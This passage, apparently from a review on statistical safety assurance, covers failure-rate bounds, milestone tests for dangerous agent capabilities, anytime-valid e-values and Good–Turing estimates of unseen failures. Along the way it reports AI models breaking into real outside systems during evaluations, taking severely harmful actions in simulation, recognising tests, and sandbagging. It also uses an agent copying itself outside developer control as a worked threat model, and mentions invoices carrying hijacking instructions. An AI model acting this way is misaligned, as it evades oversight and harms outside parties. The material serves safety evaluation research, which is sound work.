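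Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a payment system fails at most once in 2,000 uses. Before any tests, the worst case is that the system fails exactly once in 2,000 uses if the expert is right, and every time if the expert is wrong. The probability that the next use fails is then

$$y(1-x)+x=x+y-xy=0.0105$$

This is 21 times the claimed rate, almost entirely because of the 1% doubt. But a single successful test shows that the system doesn't fail every time. After $n$ clean tests, the worst case puts the doubt at some rate $z$ that is high enough to do harm but low enough to have survived the tests. The clean record reduces the weight of that doubt from $x$ to

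$$d(z)=\frac{x\,(1-z)^n}{x\,(1-z)^n+(1-x)\,(1-y)^n}$$

The probability that the next use fails is then at most the largest value that $y+(z-y)\,d(z)$ can take for any $z$.

Bishop and colleagues calculated the following values for a claimed failure rate of one in 2,000 uses, or 0.05%. In the last column, the expert also gives a 50% chance that the system has no faults.

| Clean tests | 90% confident | 99% confident | 99% confident, 50% chance of no faults |
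|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% | 1.02% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% | 0.060% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% | 0.032% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% | 0.019% |

The figures fall quickly, but those in the first two columns never drop below the expert's original 0.05%, however many tests the system passes. The third column can approach zero because a long run of tests without failures makes it more and more likely that the system has no faults.

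The gains may be smaller than they look. After 50 clean tests, a person who treats all failure rates as equally likely would put the chance that the next use fails at 1 in 52, or 1.9%. The expert with 99% confidence arrives at 0.057% from the same tests, so the whole difference comes from the expert's belief. Anyone who relies on the lower figure should ask what justifies the 99% confidence.

For a simple protection system, the expert could point to a small design and a formal proof. Nobody has comparable grounds for believing that a large language model has no faults, or that it fails less than once in 2,000 uses when strangers can send it anything. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests partly solving this problem for self-driving cars by pairing the learned system with a separate safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional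 methods, and basing the strong prior on that subsystem. For the invoice agent, the software that enforces the signature rule could be that subsystem.

Bishop and colleagues also acknowledge that experts are poor at judging very small probabilities, and that a required failure rate below $y$ would force them to state a second belief about such probabilities. Salako and Muhammad add that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The worst-case prior for the next use may not be the worst for the next 1,000, so the assessor has to repeat the calculation for each claim. Conservatism also requires many more tests. In the earlier example of 46 future uses, one set of partial beliefs raised the number of failure-free tests needed from 4,602 to 46,861. With weaker beliefs, a single failure can make the claim impossible to support, no matter how many successes follow.

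*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, when tests aren't assumed to be independent and the prior evidence is weak, more tests without failures can eventually lower an assessor's conservative confidence. This can happen because closely related tests would also produce a long unbroken run of successes, and an assessor who has no evidence against that explanation can't dismiss it.

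The basic lesson about doubt needs much less mathematics. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a claim that the failure rate is at most $q_L$, which is correct with probability $p_L$. If the claim is wrong, the rate is at most $q_H$. The probability of an accident on the next use is then at most

$$p_L\,q_L+(1-p_L)\,q_H$$

If someone is 99% confident that a system's failure rate is one in a billion, and the worst alternative is one in 1,000, the worst-case chance of failure per use is about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and improving the claim to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. Early in a system's life, it is therefore far more useful to reduce the chance of a mistake in the safety argument than to claim a lower failure rate. Use without failures also lowers the worst-case figure,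 but slowly. Someone who is 80% confident in a rate of one in 100,000 has to see 1,000 uses without a failure before they can put that figure at one in 10,000.

### Combining a proof with tests

A proof and a clean record can support each other if the testers concentrate on what the proof left open. Suppose a verifier has proved that a system is safe for 95% of its inputs, weighted by how often they occur. On its own, this limits the failure rate to 5%. The testers then draw 300 random inputs from the other 5% and see no failures, so at 95% confidence, at most about 1% of those inputs fail. If $w$ is the weight of the open part, the overall bound is

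$$w\,(1-\alpha^{1/n})\approx 0.05\times 0.01=0.0005$$

This is 0.05%. Without the proof, 300 clean tests would give a bound of about 1%, and reaching 0.05% would take about 6,000.

The testers lose this advantage if they draw the 300 inputs from the whole input space. Only about 15 would then fall in the open part, so a run without failures would bound the failure rate there at 18% and the overall rate at 0.9%, which is hardly better than the bound they would get without the proof.

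For the fraud-scoring network, the proof alone allowed up to 200 failures a year, and 300 tests without failures in the open regions would lower that bound to about two. Like the earlier bound, the new one depends on the company's payment records and doesn't hold against a fraudster who deliberately targets the open regions.

The proof also has to be correct. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the verifier has a bug, and that with the bug the system might fail on up to 10% of the inputs that were supposedly proved safe. In the example with 95% proved, this adds about 0.1 percentage points to the risk, twice as much as the bound from the proof and tests together. More tests in the unproved part would not reduce this added risk, so the next day's work should go into checking the verifier.

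### Dangerous tasks with several steps

In tests for dangerous capabilities, a clean record means that the agent never succeeded at the task being tested, such as setting up its own servers or acquiring money. These tasks take many steps, and agents complete them so rarely that evaluators learn little from a few full attempts. Phuong and colleagues therefore introduced a method in 2024 that divides a task into *milestones*. Evaluators prepare a starting state for each milestone and run the agent from it a few times.

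In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what this kind of clean record implies about an agent that can keep trying. They model a task as $k$ milestones that the agent must pass in order. The agent can make up to $B$ attempts, each at a single milestone, and an attempt at milestone $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$. The risk depends heavily on how much progress a failed attempt erases.

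Suppose an agent tries to run a copy of itself outside its developer's control. It has to open an account with a hosting company, rent a server, transfer its files and start the copy. If the hosting company deletes the account after any mistake, the agent has to start over, so it needs four successes in a row. If nobody notices its mistakes, it keeps its progress and needs only four successes in total. With a checkpoint, a failure erases only part of its progress. For example, the agent might keep the rented server but have to transfer the files again whenever the copy fails to start.

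To bound the risk, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count the ways in which the agent can finish. If every failure erases all progress, the agent finishes with an unbroken run of $k$ successes. That run can end at attempt $k$, at attempt $B$ or anywhere between, so there are $B-k+1$ possible windows for it. The agent succeeds throughout any given window with probability at most $p_1p_2\cdots p_k$, and adding up the windows gives a bound. If checkpoints divide the task into $a$ segments, the agent needs one unbroken run for each segment, and the bound becomes

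$$\Pr(\text{completion within }B)\ \le\ \binom{B-k+a}{a}\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i$$

The binomial coefficient counts the possible positions of the $a$ runs. The results below are for a budget of 20 attempts and a 5% chance of success at each of four milestones.

| What a failure erases | Ways to place the runs | Bound on completion |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 17 | 0.011% |
| Progress since a checkpoint halfway | 153 | 0.096% |
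| Nothing | 4,845 | 3.0% |

The bound is always valid but can be loose, because it counts some outcomes more than once. In the last row, the exact probability is 1.6%, which is still about 150 times the risk when failures erase everything.

### What forty failed attempts certify

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to published results from Phuong and colleagues, who tested two Gemini 1.0 models on a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues reported a Bayesian upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a single complete trial succeeds, and made no claim about repeated attempts.

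The reanalysis asks how many attempts an agent with this record could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The calculation begins like the one for a clean record of ordinary tests. If the agent has the same chance $p$ at each milestone, it fails all 40 runs with probability $(1-p)^{40}$. Setting this equal to 2.5% gives

$$p=1-0.025^{1/40}\approx 0.088$$

Given the record, the product of the four probabilities is also largest when they are equal, so it is at most $0.088^4$, or about 0.00006. At that value, the total probability across windows stays within 1% for up to 166 windows, which is the number in a budget of 169 attempts. A more exact computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, however, the same record covers only 10 attempts. An agent that makes ten attempts an hour would reach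 that limit in one hour, compared with about 17 hours for the limit of 169.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also varied the number of tests, again with four milestones and a 1% limit.

| Clean tests per milestone | Attempts covered if a failure erases everything | Attempts covered if it erases nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests roughly halves the agent's largest plausible chance of passing each milestone. If a failure erases all the agent's progress, this divides the product of the four chances by about 16, so the agent can have about 16 times as many attempts for the same risk. If the agent keeps its progress, the permitted number of attempts only about doubles. Evaluators who don't know which rule applies should therefore use the smaller number of attempts, or find out what happens after a failure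 in the real environment before they pay for more tests.

### How to divide the tests

If all the segments are hard to complete within the budget, evaluators should test every milestone equally often. But checkpoints can create segments that the agent is almost sure to complete in time, and tests of those are nearly worthless. Suppose three milestones form one segment and a fourth stands alone, and the agent has a 1% chance at each. It needs about 100 attempts to pass the single milestone, but about a million to pass the segment of three. With a budget of 10,000 attempts, the single milestone uses up very little, so evaluators should split almost all of the tests equally among the other three.

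The change is gradual. With a budget of about 200 attempts, the single milestone should still get about half as many tests as each of the others. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues proved these shares only in the limit of very small risk, and the best division for a particular budget can differ somewhat.

The total number of tests also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. For a risk limit of one in 10,000 and a budget of a million attempts, evaluators need about 1,200 tests across four milestones, all without a success by the agent, if a failure erases all its progress. They need about 16 million if a failure erases none. They have to choose which milestones to test, and how often, before seeing any results. If the agent succeeds even once, evaluators can no longer certify anything with this method and need a different calculation.

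### The transport assumption

All these bounds depend on the *transport assumption* that what evaluators measured in testing also bounds what happens in deployment. For the invoice agent, this means that real invoices are no more likely to cause a failure than the test invoices were. For milestones, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues require that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route to the goal. The agent may change its strategy or remember earlier attempts, but its chance of passing each milestone must never exceed the chance measured in testing, whatever has happened before. The tests don't show whether these conditions hold.

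It isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average. Suppose a task has two milestones and a hidden condition, such as a password left in a shared folder, holds in 10% of deployments. The agent passes both milestones if it has the password and neither if it doesn't. Evaluators who set up each test afresh would measure a 10% chance of passing each milestone. If the attempts were independent, the agent would have a 1% chance of completing the task in two attempts. The true chance is 10%, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

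The assumption can also fail if the prepared states differ from those an agent reaches by itself, or if the agent learns from its mistakes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite findings by Højmark and colleagues that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete a whole task. Even small errors matter because they multiply across milestones. If the agent's chance at each of the four milestones were twice as high in deployment as in testing, the product of those chances would be 16 times as large, and the same forty clean runs would cover 13 attempts instead of 169.

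## Statistical conclusions that stay valid at any stopping point

Testers usually watch results as they come in, and they may stop once the record looks good enough or carry on after a disappointing week. Statisticians call this *optional stopping*. It can make an ordinary test or confidence interval wrong far more often than its stated error rate implies, even if every recorded result is correct.

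Suppose the invoice company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its agent fails on fewer than 1% of invoices. A plan that allows no failures requires 299 clean tests, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The agent fails on test 180. A plan that allows one failure requires 473 tests in total, so the testers continue to 473. If the agent fails a second time, they continue to 628, which is how many tests a plan that allows two failures requires. Each plan would have been sound if they had chosen it at the start. But an agent that fails on exactly 1% of invoices has a 5.0% chance of passing the first plan, a 7.6% chance of passing one of the first two, and a 9.3% chance of passing one of the three.

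Discarding the record and starting again after each failure, without repairing anything, is worse because the same agent is certain to pass 299 tests in a row eventually. This takes about 1,900 tests on average, which an automated system might run in an afternoon.

An ordinary 95% method has a 5% chance of error at any one look, but a tester who chooses when to stop can stop at the first favourable result. Ten independent looks would give a 40% chance of at least one error. The chance is lower when each look includes the data from earlier ones. McPherson put it at nearly 20% for ten such looks, according to Gluud and Thorlund (2025) in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. With unlimited looks the chance approaches 100%, which is why the statistician Francis Anscombe spoke in 1954 of "sampling to a foregone conclusion". In an anonymous survey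 of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

Evaluations of AI agents have the same problem. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated a leaderboard on which evaluators repeatedly checked an ordinary confidence interval and stopped at the first favourable result, and found a false-positive rate of 61%. In simulated survey experiments with up to 100 million respondents, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found false-positive rates above 90% for conventional tests and below 5% for tests designed for continuous monitoring.

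Stopping early does not invalidate the bound if the reason for stopping is unrelated to the results. If the company planned 400 tests and its budget ran out after 299 without a failure, it can report the usual bound for 299 tests.

### Planned looks in clinical trials

Medical researchers often have good reason to check the results early, because patients in a trial may be receiving the worse treatment. Their older method is the planned *interim analysis*, which uses a stricter threshold at each look than a single analysis would. McPherson calculated that with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each keeps the overall error rate at 5%. Later methods made the early thresholds stricter than the late ones, or let researchers change the dates of the looks without exceeding a set overall error rate.

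The US FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline by drug regulators and companies from several regions, says researchers should specify the number and timing of interim analyses, and the rule for acting on them, before the trial begins. It also says an independent committee should review the interim results. The draft warns that a trial stopped early because the treatment works provides less information about the treatment's safety and tends to overestimate its benefit, since trials are more likely to stop when the data are extreme. An AI safety evaluation could use the same kind of plan, but the guideline excludes unplanned changes, which are common when a release date moves.

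### Betting against a hypothesis

A conclusion is *anytime-valid* if its error rate holds no matter how the testers decided when to stop. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains such methods as a betting game. A sceptic starts with €1 and bets against a hypothesis, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis were true. If the hypothesis is true, no strategy can be expected to make money, so a large fortune is evidence that it is false.

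An *e-value* is a number $E\ge 0$, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. An *e-process* is a running series $E_1, E_2, \dots$ that has this property wherever the tester stops:

$$\mathbb{E}[E_\tau]\le 1\quad\text{for every stopping rule }\tau$$

The rule may use all the results so far, but not future ones. *Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often such evidence can mislead. If the hypothesis is true, then

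$$\Pr(E_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{ for some } t)\le\alpha$$

The chance that the evidence *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For an error rate of 5%, the threshold is 20. To see why, suppose the sceptic had more than a one in 20 chance of reaching €20. Stopping at that point would then yield more than €1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

For estimates, the counterpart is a *confidence sequence*, a range $C_t$ that the tester updates after each result, with

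$$\Pr(\theta\in C_t\ \text{ for all } t)\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\theta$ is the true value. An ordinary confidence interval satisfies this only at a single sample size fixed in advance. According to the textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), every anytime-valid method that can't be improved upon must rest on nonnegative martingales, the mathematical description of a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

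### 373 clean tests

To show that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of invoices, the testers bet against the hypothesis that its failure rate is at least 1%. They have to choose an alternative to bet on, and pick 0.2%. After each test, they multiply the evidence by the probability of the result at 0.2%, divided by its probability at 1%:

$$\text{clean test: }\ \frac{0.998}{0.99}\approx 1.0081\qquad\qquad \text{failure: }\ \frac{0.002}{0.01}=0.2$$

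If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average factor is 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, and at higher rates it is lower. The product is therefore an e-process, and the testers can accept the claim as soon as it reaches 20. Without a failure, reaching 20 takes 373 tests. One failure divides the product by five, so the agent needs 200 more clean tests, or 573 clean tests in all.

The 299-test plan is also a bet, and it stakes all the money on every test. A clean test multiplies the evidence by 1/0.99, and a failure multiplies it by zero. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it, because no later result can bring the evidence back from zero. The testers could also split their €1 equally between the two bets, since the average of two e-processes is also an e-process.

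| Bet | Clean tests needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on each test | 299 | impossible | impossible |
| On a failure rate of 0.2% | 373 | 573 | 773 |
| Half on each | 326 | 659 | 859 |

The 74 extra tests in the second row let the testers continue after a failure. Even an agent that fails on only 0.2% of invoices, a fifth of the allowed rate, has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 299 tests, which would end the strict plan without a result. With the second bet, the evidence for such an agent is certain to reach 20 eventually, after about 620 tests on average.

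This bet works less well for an agent that only just meets the requirement. If the true failure rate is between about 0.5% and 1%, the evidence tends to shrink and may never reach 20, even though the claim is true. The testers could have bet on 0.5% instead, but they must choose before they see the data, because trying several bets and reporting the best one makes a false conclusion more likely, as optional stopping does in a conventional test.

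A confidence sequence comes from testing every possible failure rate in the same way, each time betting on a rate one fifth as high, and keeping the rates for which the evidence against them is below 20. After 1,000 clean tests, this excludes all rates above 0.37%, compared with 0.30% for the ordinary zero-failure bound. If the next test fails, the 0.37% limit rises to 0.57%.

Such methods can need far more data when the results are amounts of money instead of passes and failures. Li and colleagues evaluated poker-playing agents, and their exact confidence sequence requires a limit on how much a single hand can win or lose. If outcomes lie between $-B$ and $B$, the half-width of the range after $t$ observations is at least $4B\ln(2/\alpha)/t$, however little the results vary. If a faulty invoice payment could lose a company up to €10,000, every loss lies within €5,000 of the midpoint, so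 $B$ is €5,000. Estimating the average loss per invoice to within €1 at 95% confidence would then take about 74,000 tests, even if none of them showed a loss. An approximate method avoids this minimum, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

### Certificates that can lapse

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) applies these tests to a robot that learns while it operates. A safety filter corrects the robot's steering to keep it away from obstacles. Because the filter uses an imperfect model of how the robot moves, it adds a safety margin. A small margin may not cover the model's errors, while a large one makes the robot slow or leaves it no permitted move.

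The robot starts with a large margin that its designers already know to be safe. For each of several smaller candidates, the program tests the hypothesis that the model's error has at least a probability $\alpha$ of exceeding that margin. After each step, it multiplies the evidence by

$$1+\lambda(\alpha-Z)$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\lambda\approx 0.808$, these are exactly the factors in the invoice example. The program certifies a margin when the evidence reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a false certificate. Normally, testing many candidates at once would require a stricter threshold. Here it doesn't, because a larger margin always has at least as much evidence in its favour as a smaller one.

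The certificate means only that the risk was below $\alpha$ at some point during the test, and it doesn't show when. In an example with simulated share prices, the program tested limits on the daily loss, with $\alpha$ at 5%. It certified a limit of 2.3% on day 725. The risk of a larger daily loss was below 5% that day, but it later rose above 5% again.

The controller therefore uses two thresholds, a lower one, $\alpha$, for certifying a margin and a higher one, $\alpha_0$, for using it. At every step, it calculates how much the risk could have grown since the test, given changes in the robot's position, its steering and the disturbances acting on it. If the possible increase is larger than $\alpha_0-\alpha$, the certificate can no longer be used, and the robot returns to the large margin unless another certificate still qualifies. New tests start at regular intervals and run in parallel,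 sharing the error budget $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk of exceeding the margin in use stays within $\alpha_0$ at every step.

Trakas and colleagues simulated a robot in a maze, with $\alpha_0$ at 30% and 200 runs for each version of the method. None of their versions exceeded the risk limit in any run. Two existing methods exceeded it at least once in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs, but those methods are designed to keep the average risk over time within the limit, not the risk at every step. The best version cut the average margin by 48% in one setting and the mission time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. A version with cruder estimates of how fast the risk could grow kept 97% of the full margin and saved no time.

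A 30% risk per step is high, though exceeding the margin doesn't necessarily mean a collision. The paper also derives an upper bound on the chance that the robot ever leaves the safe region during a run. With these settings and $\delta$ at 20%, the bound reaches 100% within five steps of the earliest possible certificate, so it gives no guarantee for a whole run.

For the robot, geometry and bounds on the disturbances limit how quickly the risk can grow. Nobody has a comparable limit for a language-model agent when suppliers change their invoices, but the company can still repeat its tests. If it plans five series of tests over the year and divides the 5% error rate equally among them, the evidence in each series must reach 100 instead of 20, which takes 573 clean tests per series.

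### Stopping with a failure and stopping with a pass

Testers often use earlier results to choose each new test, concentrating on whatever seems weakest. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses two e-processes for this kind of search. One tests the claim that the system performs well enough on every sizeable group of inputs. The other tests the auditor's claim that their strategy will find a weak group within a stated number of tests. If the evidence against the auditor's claim is strong enough, the system passes that audit.

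An auditor who already knew which group was weak could prove the weakness with as few as 15 to 25 observations. But Zhou and colleagues proved that no anytime-valid test can usefully declare a pass before the budget is used up, because the auditor might still find a weakness on the next attempt. An audit that is cut short can therefore report a proven failure, but not a pass. A pass also depends on the auditor's skill. In the researchers' experiments, weaker auditors often passed systems that had a failure deliberately built in.

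### Errors that no stopping rule can correct

Anytime-valid methods do not make tests representative. They give no protection if the mail server strips attachments or if the 373 invoices come from only 20 templates. The e-process is valid only if, under the hypothesis, each new test has at least a 1% chance of failing regardless of earlier results.

Unreported test series are another gap. If a company runs 20 independent series on agents that each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one reaches an e-value of 20 can be as high as 64%. Reporting only that series would be misleading, even if its e-value is calculated correctly. If the company reports every series, it can average their e-values. For example, one series at 20 and four at 0.5 average 4.4, well short of the threshold. Li and colleagues recommend publishing every outcome up to the stopping point, together with the stopping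 rule and the settings, so that others can recheck the result. Outsiders can then see whether a series was stopped at a favourable point, but they also need a register of planned tests to know whether there were other series.

Clean tests from before a change to the agent can't count towards the 373 for the new version without a separate argument that the change made no difference. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adopts a strict rule for a related problem, deciding which updates to accept when an unreliable checker guides a model's training. Any change to the checker, or to the process that generates the model's answers, starts a new certification stage with fresh data and its own share of the error budget. If no acceptance rule qualifies at that stage, the system accepts no updates.

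## Dangers that may lie in the untested part

If the invoice company had chosen at random which six of the ten risk areas to test, the results would also be some evidence about the other four. But evaluators usually skip a test because it is slow, expensive or hard to set up, and systems often fail more in the situations those tests would cover.

### Easy tests first

Little published data exists on the order in which companies run safety tests, but they have a clear incentive to run the quick ones first. An existing benchmark takes an afternoon to run, while a working copy of the month-end reconciliation may take weeks to build. If evaluators start with whatever is ready, they run out of time for the slow and unfamiliar tests.

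Suppose the plan contains 800 tests with single invoices, on which the agent fails 0.2% of the time, and 200 month-end reconciliations, on which it fails 5% of the time. The agent's failure rate over the whole plan is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.16%. Evaluators who run the single invoices first and stop after 800 tests will see 1.6 failures on average, which suggests a rate of 0.2%. If they had shuffled all 1,000 tests before starting, they would have seen about nine failures on average in the first 800.

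Time limits on individual tests can also leave dangers undetected. If evaluators stop every run after an hour, they miss runs in which the agent would later have got stuck and started to try unusual things. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one of them, the model first came across the outside system at its 1,816th action, so a test limited to 1,000 actions would have missed the incident. Anthropic is now adding runs with thousands of steps, impossible tasks and settings with several agents to its evaluations.

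After release, users also change the inputs a system receives. Clerks may give the agent the invoices they find most confusing. Attackers, like the fraudster who targets the fraud-scoring network's open regions, deliberately look for weak points. Suppose a certain phrase makes the agent pay the wrong account and appears by chance in one invoice in a million. A random sample of 10,000 invoices has a 99% chance of not including the phrase, but a fraudster can use it every time.

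### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts of chats and agent sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

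The researchers then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. Developers have since released newer models, which may well recognize tests even better.

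The format of the transcripts could explain part of this ability. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones. However, a model that called every chat a test and every agent session real would score only about 0.60, far below what the models achieved.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted and act on it. The researchers had to assume that the models answered honestly. They also review evidence that some models do notice tests unprompted. In one set of tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. Over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which it mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80%. In other experiments, researchers altered the internal signals linked to this awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour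 changed.

Tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Experiments have shown that models can do this, but there is much less evidence on how often they do it unprompted in real evaluations. A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nobody can get hurt. When Anthropic recreated its hacking incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In all the harmful runs, the model believed the situation was fake in some way. Since it was right, these rates may overstate how often the models would act this way if they believed the harm was real.

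The invoice agent's clean record over 400 hijacking attempts would be weaker evidence if the agent could recognise tests. Suppose it recognises 320 of the 400 test invoices and is always careful with those. Only the other 80 tests show how it treats real invoices, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.75% to 3.7%. If it recognises all 400, the record supports no bound. The company can't calculate the correct bound because it doesn't know which tests the agent recognised.

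### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Evaluators can't list the failures they have missed, but they can estimate how often a new kind will appear. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard method in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't seen yet. If $n$ is the number of runs and $f_1$ is the number of failure types seen exactly once, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next run shows a new type is

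$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose the company's testers run the agent 10,000 times and see 12 failure types exactly once each. The estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. The number of types they see more than once doesn't affect the estimate.

To see why this works, imagine setting one of the 10,000 runs aside and asking whether it shows a failure type that is missing from all the others. This is true of exactly 12 runs, the ones with the types seen once. If the next run comes from the same source, it should be a surprise about as often. In symbols, if type $i$ appears in a run with probability $p_i$, then

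$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is the chance that a run shows a type of failure that did not appear in $n-1$ earlier runs. If that chance is 0.12%, the company should expect up to six failures of new types in the next 5,000 invoices.

The estimate is not a guaranteed limit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general result that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the estimate is within

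$$\frac1n+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

of the true chance. For 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, this is about 5.1 percentage points, so the guarantee is only that the chance of a new type is below about 5.2%.

Testers can often get a tighter limit from how recently they found something new. Suppose they decide in advance to start counting after run 7,000, and the last 3,000 runs show no new type. The same calculation as for a clean record puts the chance of a new type below 0.1% with 95% confidence. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea so that testers don't have to choose a starting point. The method averages bets that start at every possible run, and its limit is anytime-valid, meaning that it holds whenever testers decide to stop. It relies on the chance of a new type never rising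 as testers discover more types.

A test of the method used 4,961 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge had identified the failures in these sessions, and a program had grouped them into 538 types. The chance that the next session would show a new type of failure started at about 15% and fell slowly to just below 10%. Certifying that it was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. When a cheaper, less reliable judge did most of the labelling, the number of sessions that needed an accurate label dropped to 896, but the total number of sessions needed rose to 8,943.

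### Software testing and the limits of the estimate

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods from ecology to *fuzzing*, in which a program (a fuzzer) generates huge numbers of inputs to make software fail. A fuzzer that has found no bugs has no failure types to count, so the simple estimate would be zero. But it can count other things, such as the paths inputs take through the software. If a new bug can only appear on a new path, the chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a new bug. For the invoice agent, testers could count sequences of tool calls. The limit would be less reliable, though, because the agent can use the same sequence to pay the right supplier or the wrong one.

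The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same source as the cases it is meant to predict. Repeated runs and repairs during testing both break this assumption. For example, if the testers run every invoice twice and the agent responds identically both times, no failure type appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero.

Many fuzzers also learn from earlier results, concentrating on inputs similar to those that reached new code. Böhme ran such a fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates became more accurate as testing went on. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that the standard estimates systematically and substantially understate the risk for these fuzzers. As the fuzzer learns, its chance of finding a particular bug goes up, so an engineer who stops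 when the estimate looks low enough might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer. The same problem arises when a red team follows up its most promising tricks.

If the testers know how their sample differs from real use, they can correct for it. Suppose half of the test invoices but only 10% of real ones are in a foreign currency, and the rest are in euros. In the method of Li, Hays and colleagues, each new failure on a foreign-currency invoice counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each one on a euro invoice as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. But nobody knows this ratio for invoices that a fraudster has yet to write. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the estimate to security only when the attacker has similar or fewer resources than the tester and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's.

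The estimate also depends on how the testers define a type of failure. If the company's 12 rare failures all came from the agent obeying hidden instructions, each in a different file format, the testers could count them as one type seen 12 times. The estimate would then drop from 0.12% to zero, even though the agent and the logs were the same. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied a related measure, the share of real cases that belong to categories with too few examples. They divided 1,533 recordings of people's movements into 14 categories by activity, then into 44 by adding the tilt of the sensor, and into 78 by adding the intensity of the movement. The estimated share of poorly covered cases rose each time. The company should settle its definition of a type before testing, for example by counting two failures as the same type if one repair would prevent both.

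Finally, the estimate does not account for how much harm a failure causes. A 0.12% chance of a new failure that costs €100 is an expected loss of €0.12 per invoice. A failure that happens once in a million invoices and costs €10 million is an expected loss of €10 per invoice, but 10,000 tests would almost certainly miss it. As Li, Hays and colleagues point out, no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if an extremely unlikely event can do unlimited damage.

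### Certificates under changed conditions

A certificate based on past data can fail even if the original sample was representative, because conditions may change. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) studies this problem in simulated power grids. Grid operators want to know whether the loss of any single line would overload another. A full calculation for every possible outage is too slow to repeat after every change, so operators use a quick estimate and skip the full calculation for outages it rates as safe.

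One way to justify this is to use past data to choose a threshold at which at most 15% of the skipped outages would cause an overload. Manoharan tested such thresholds on three grids as the load increased. That share stayed within the 15% limit on one grid but reached between 50% and 86% on the other two. On the largest grid, under heavy load, the quick estimate predicted no overload for 97% of a group of outages that all caused one. No threshold on the estimate could have separated these from the safe ones, and continually adjusting the threshold couldn't bring the share below about 50%.

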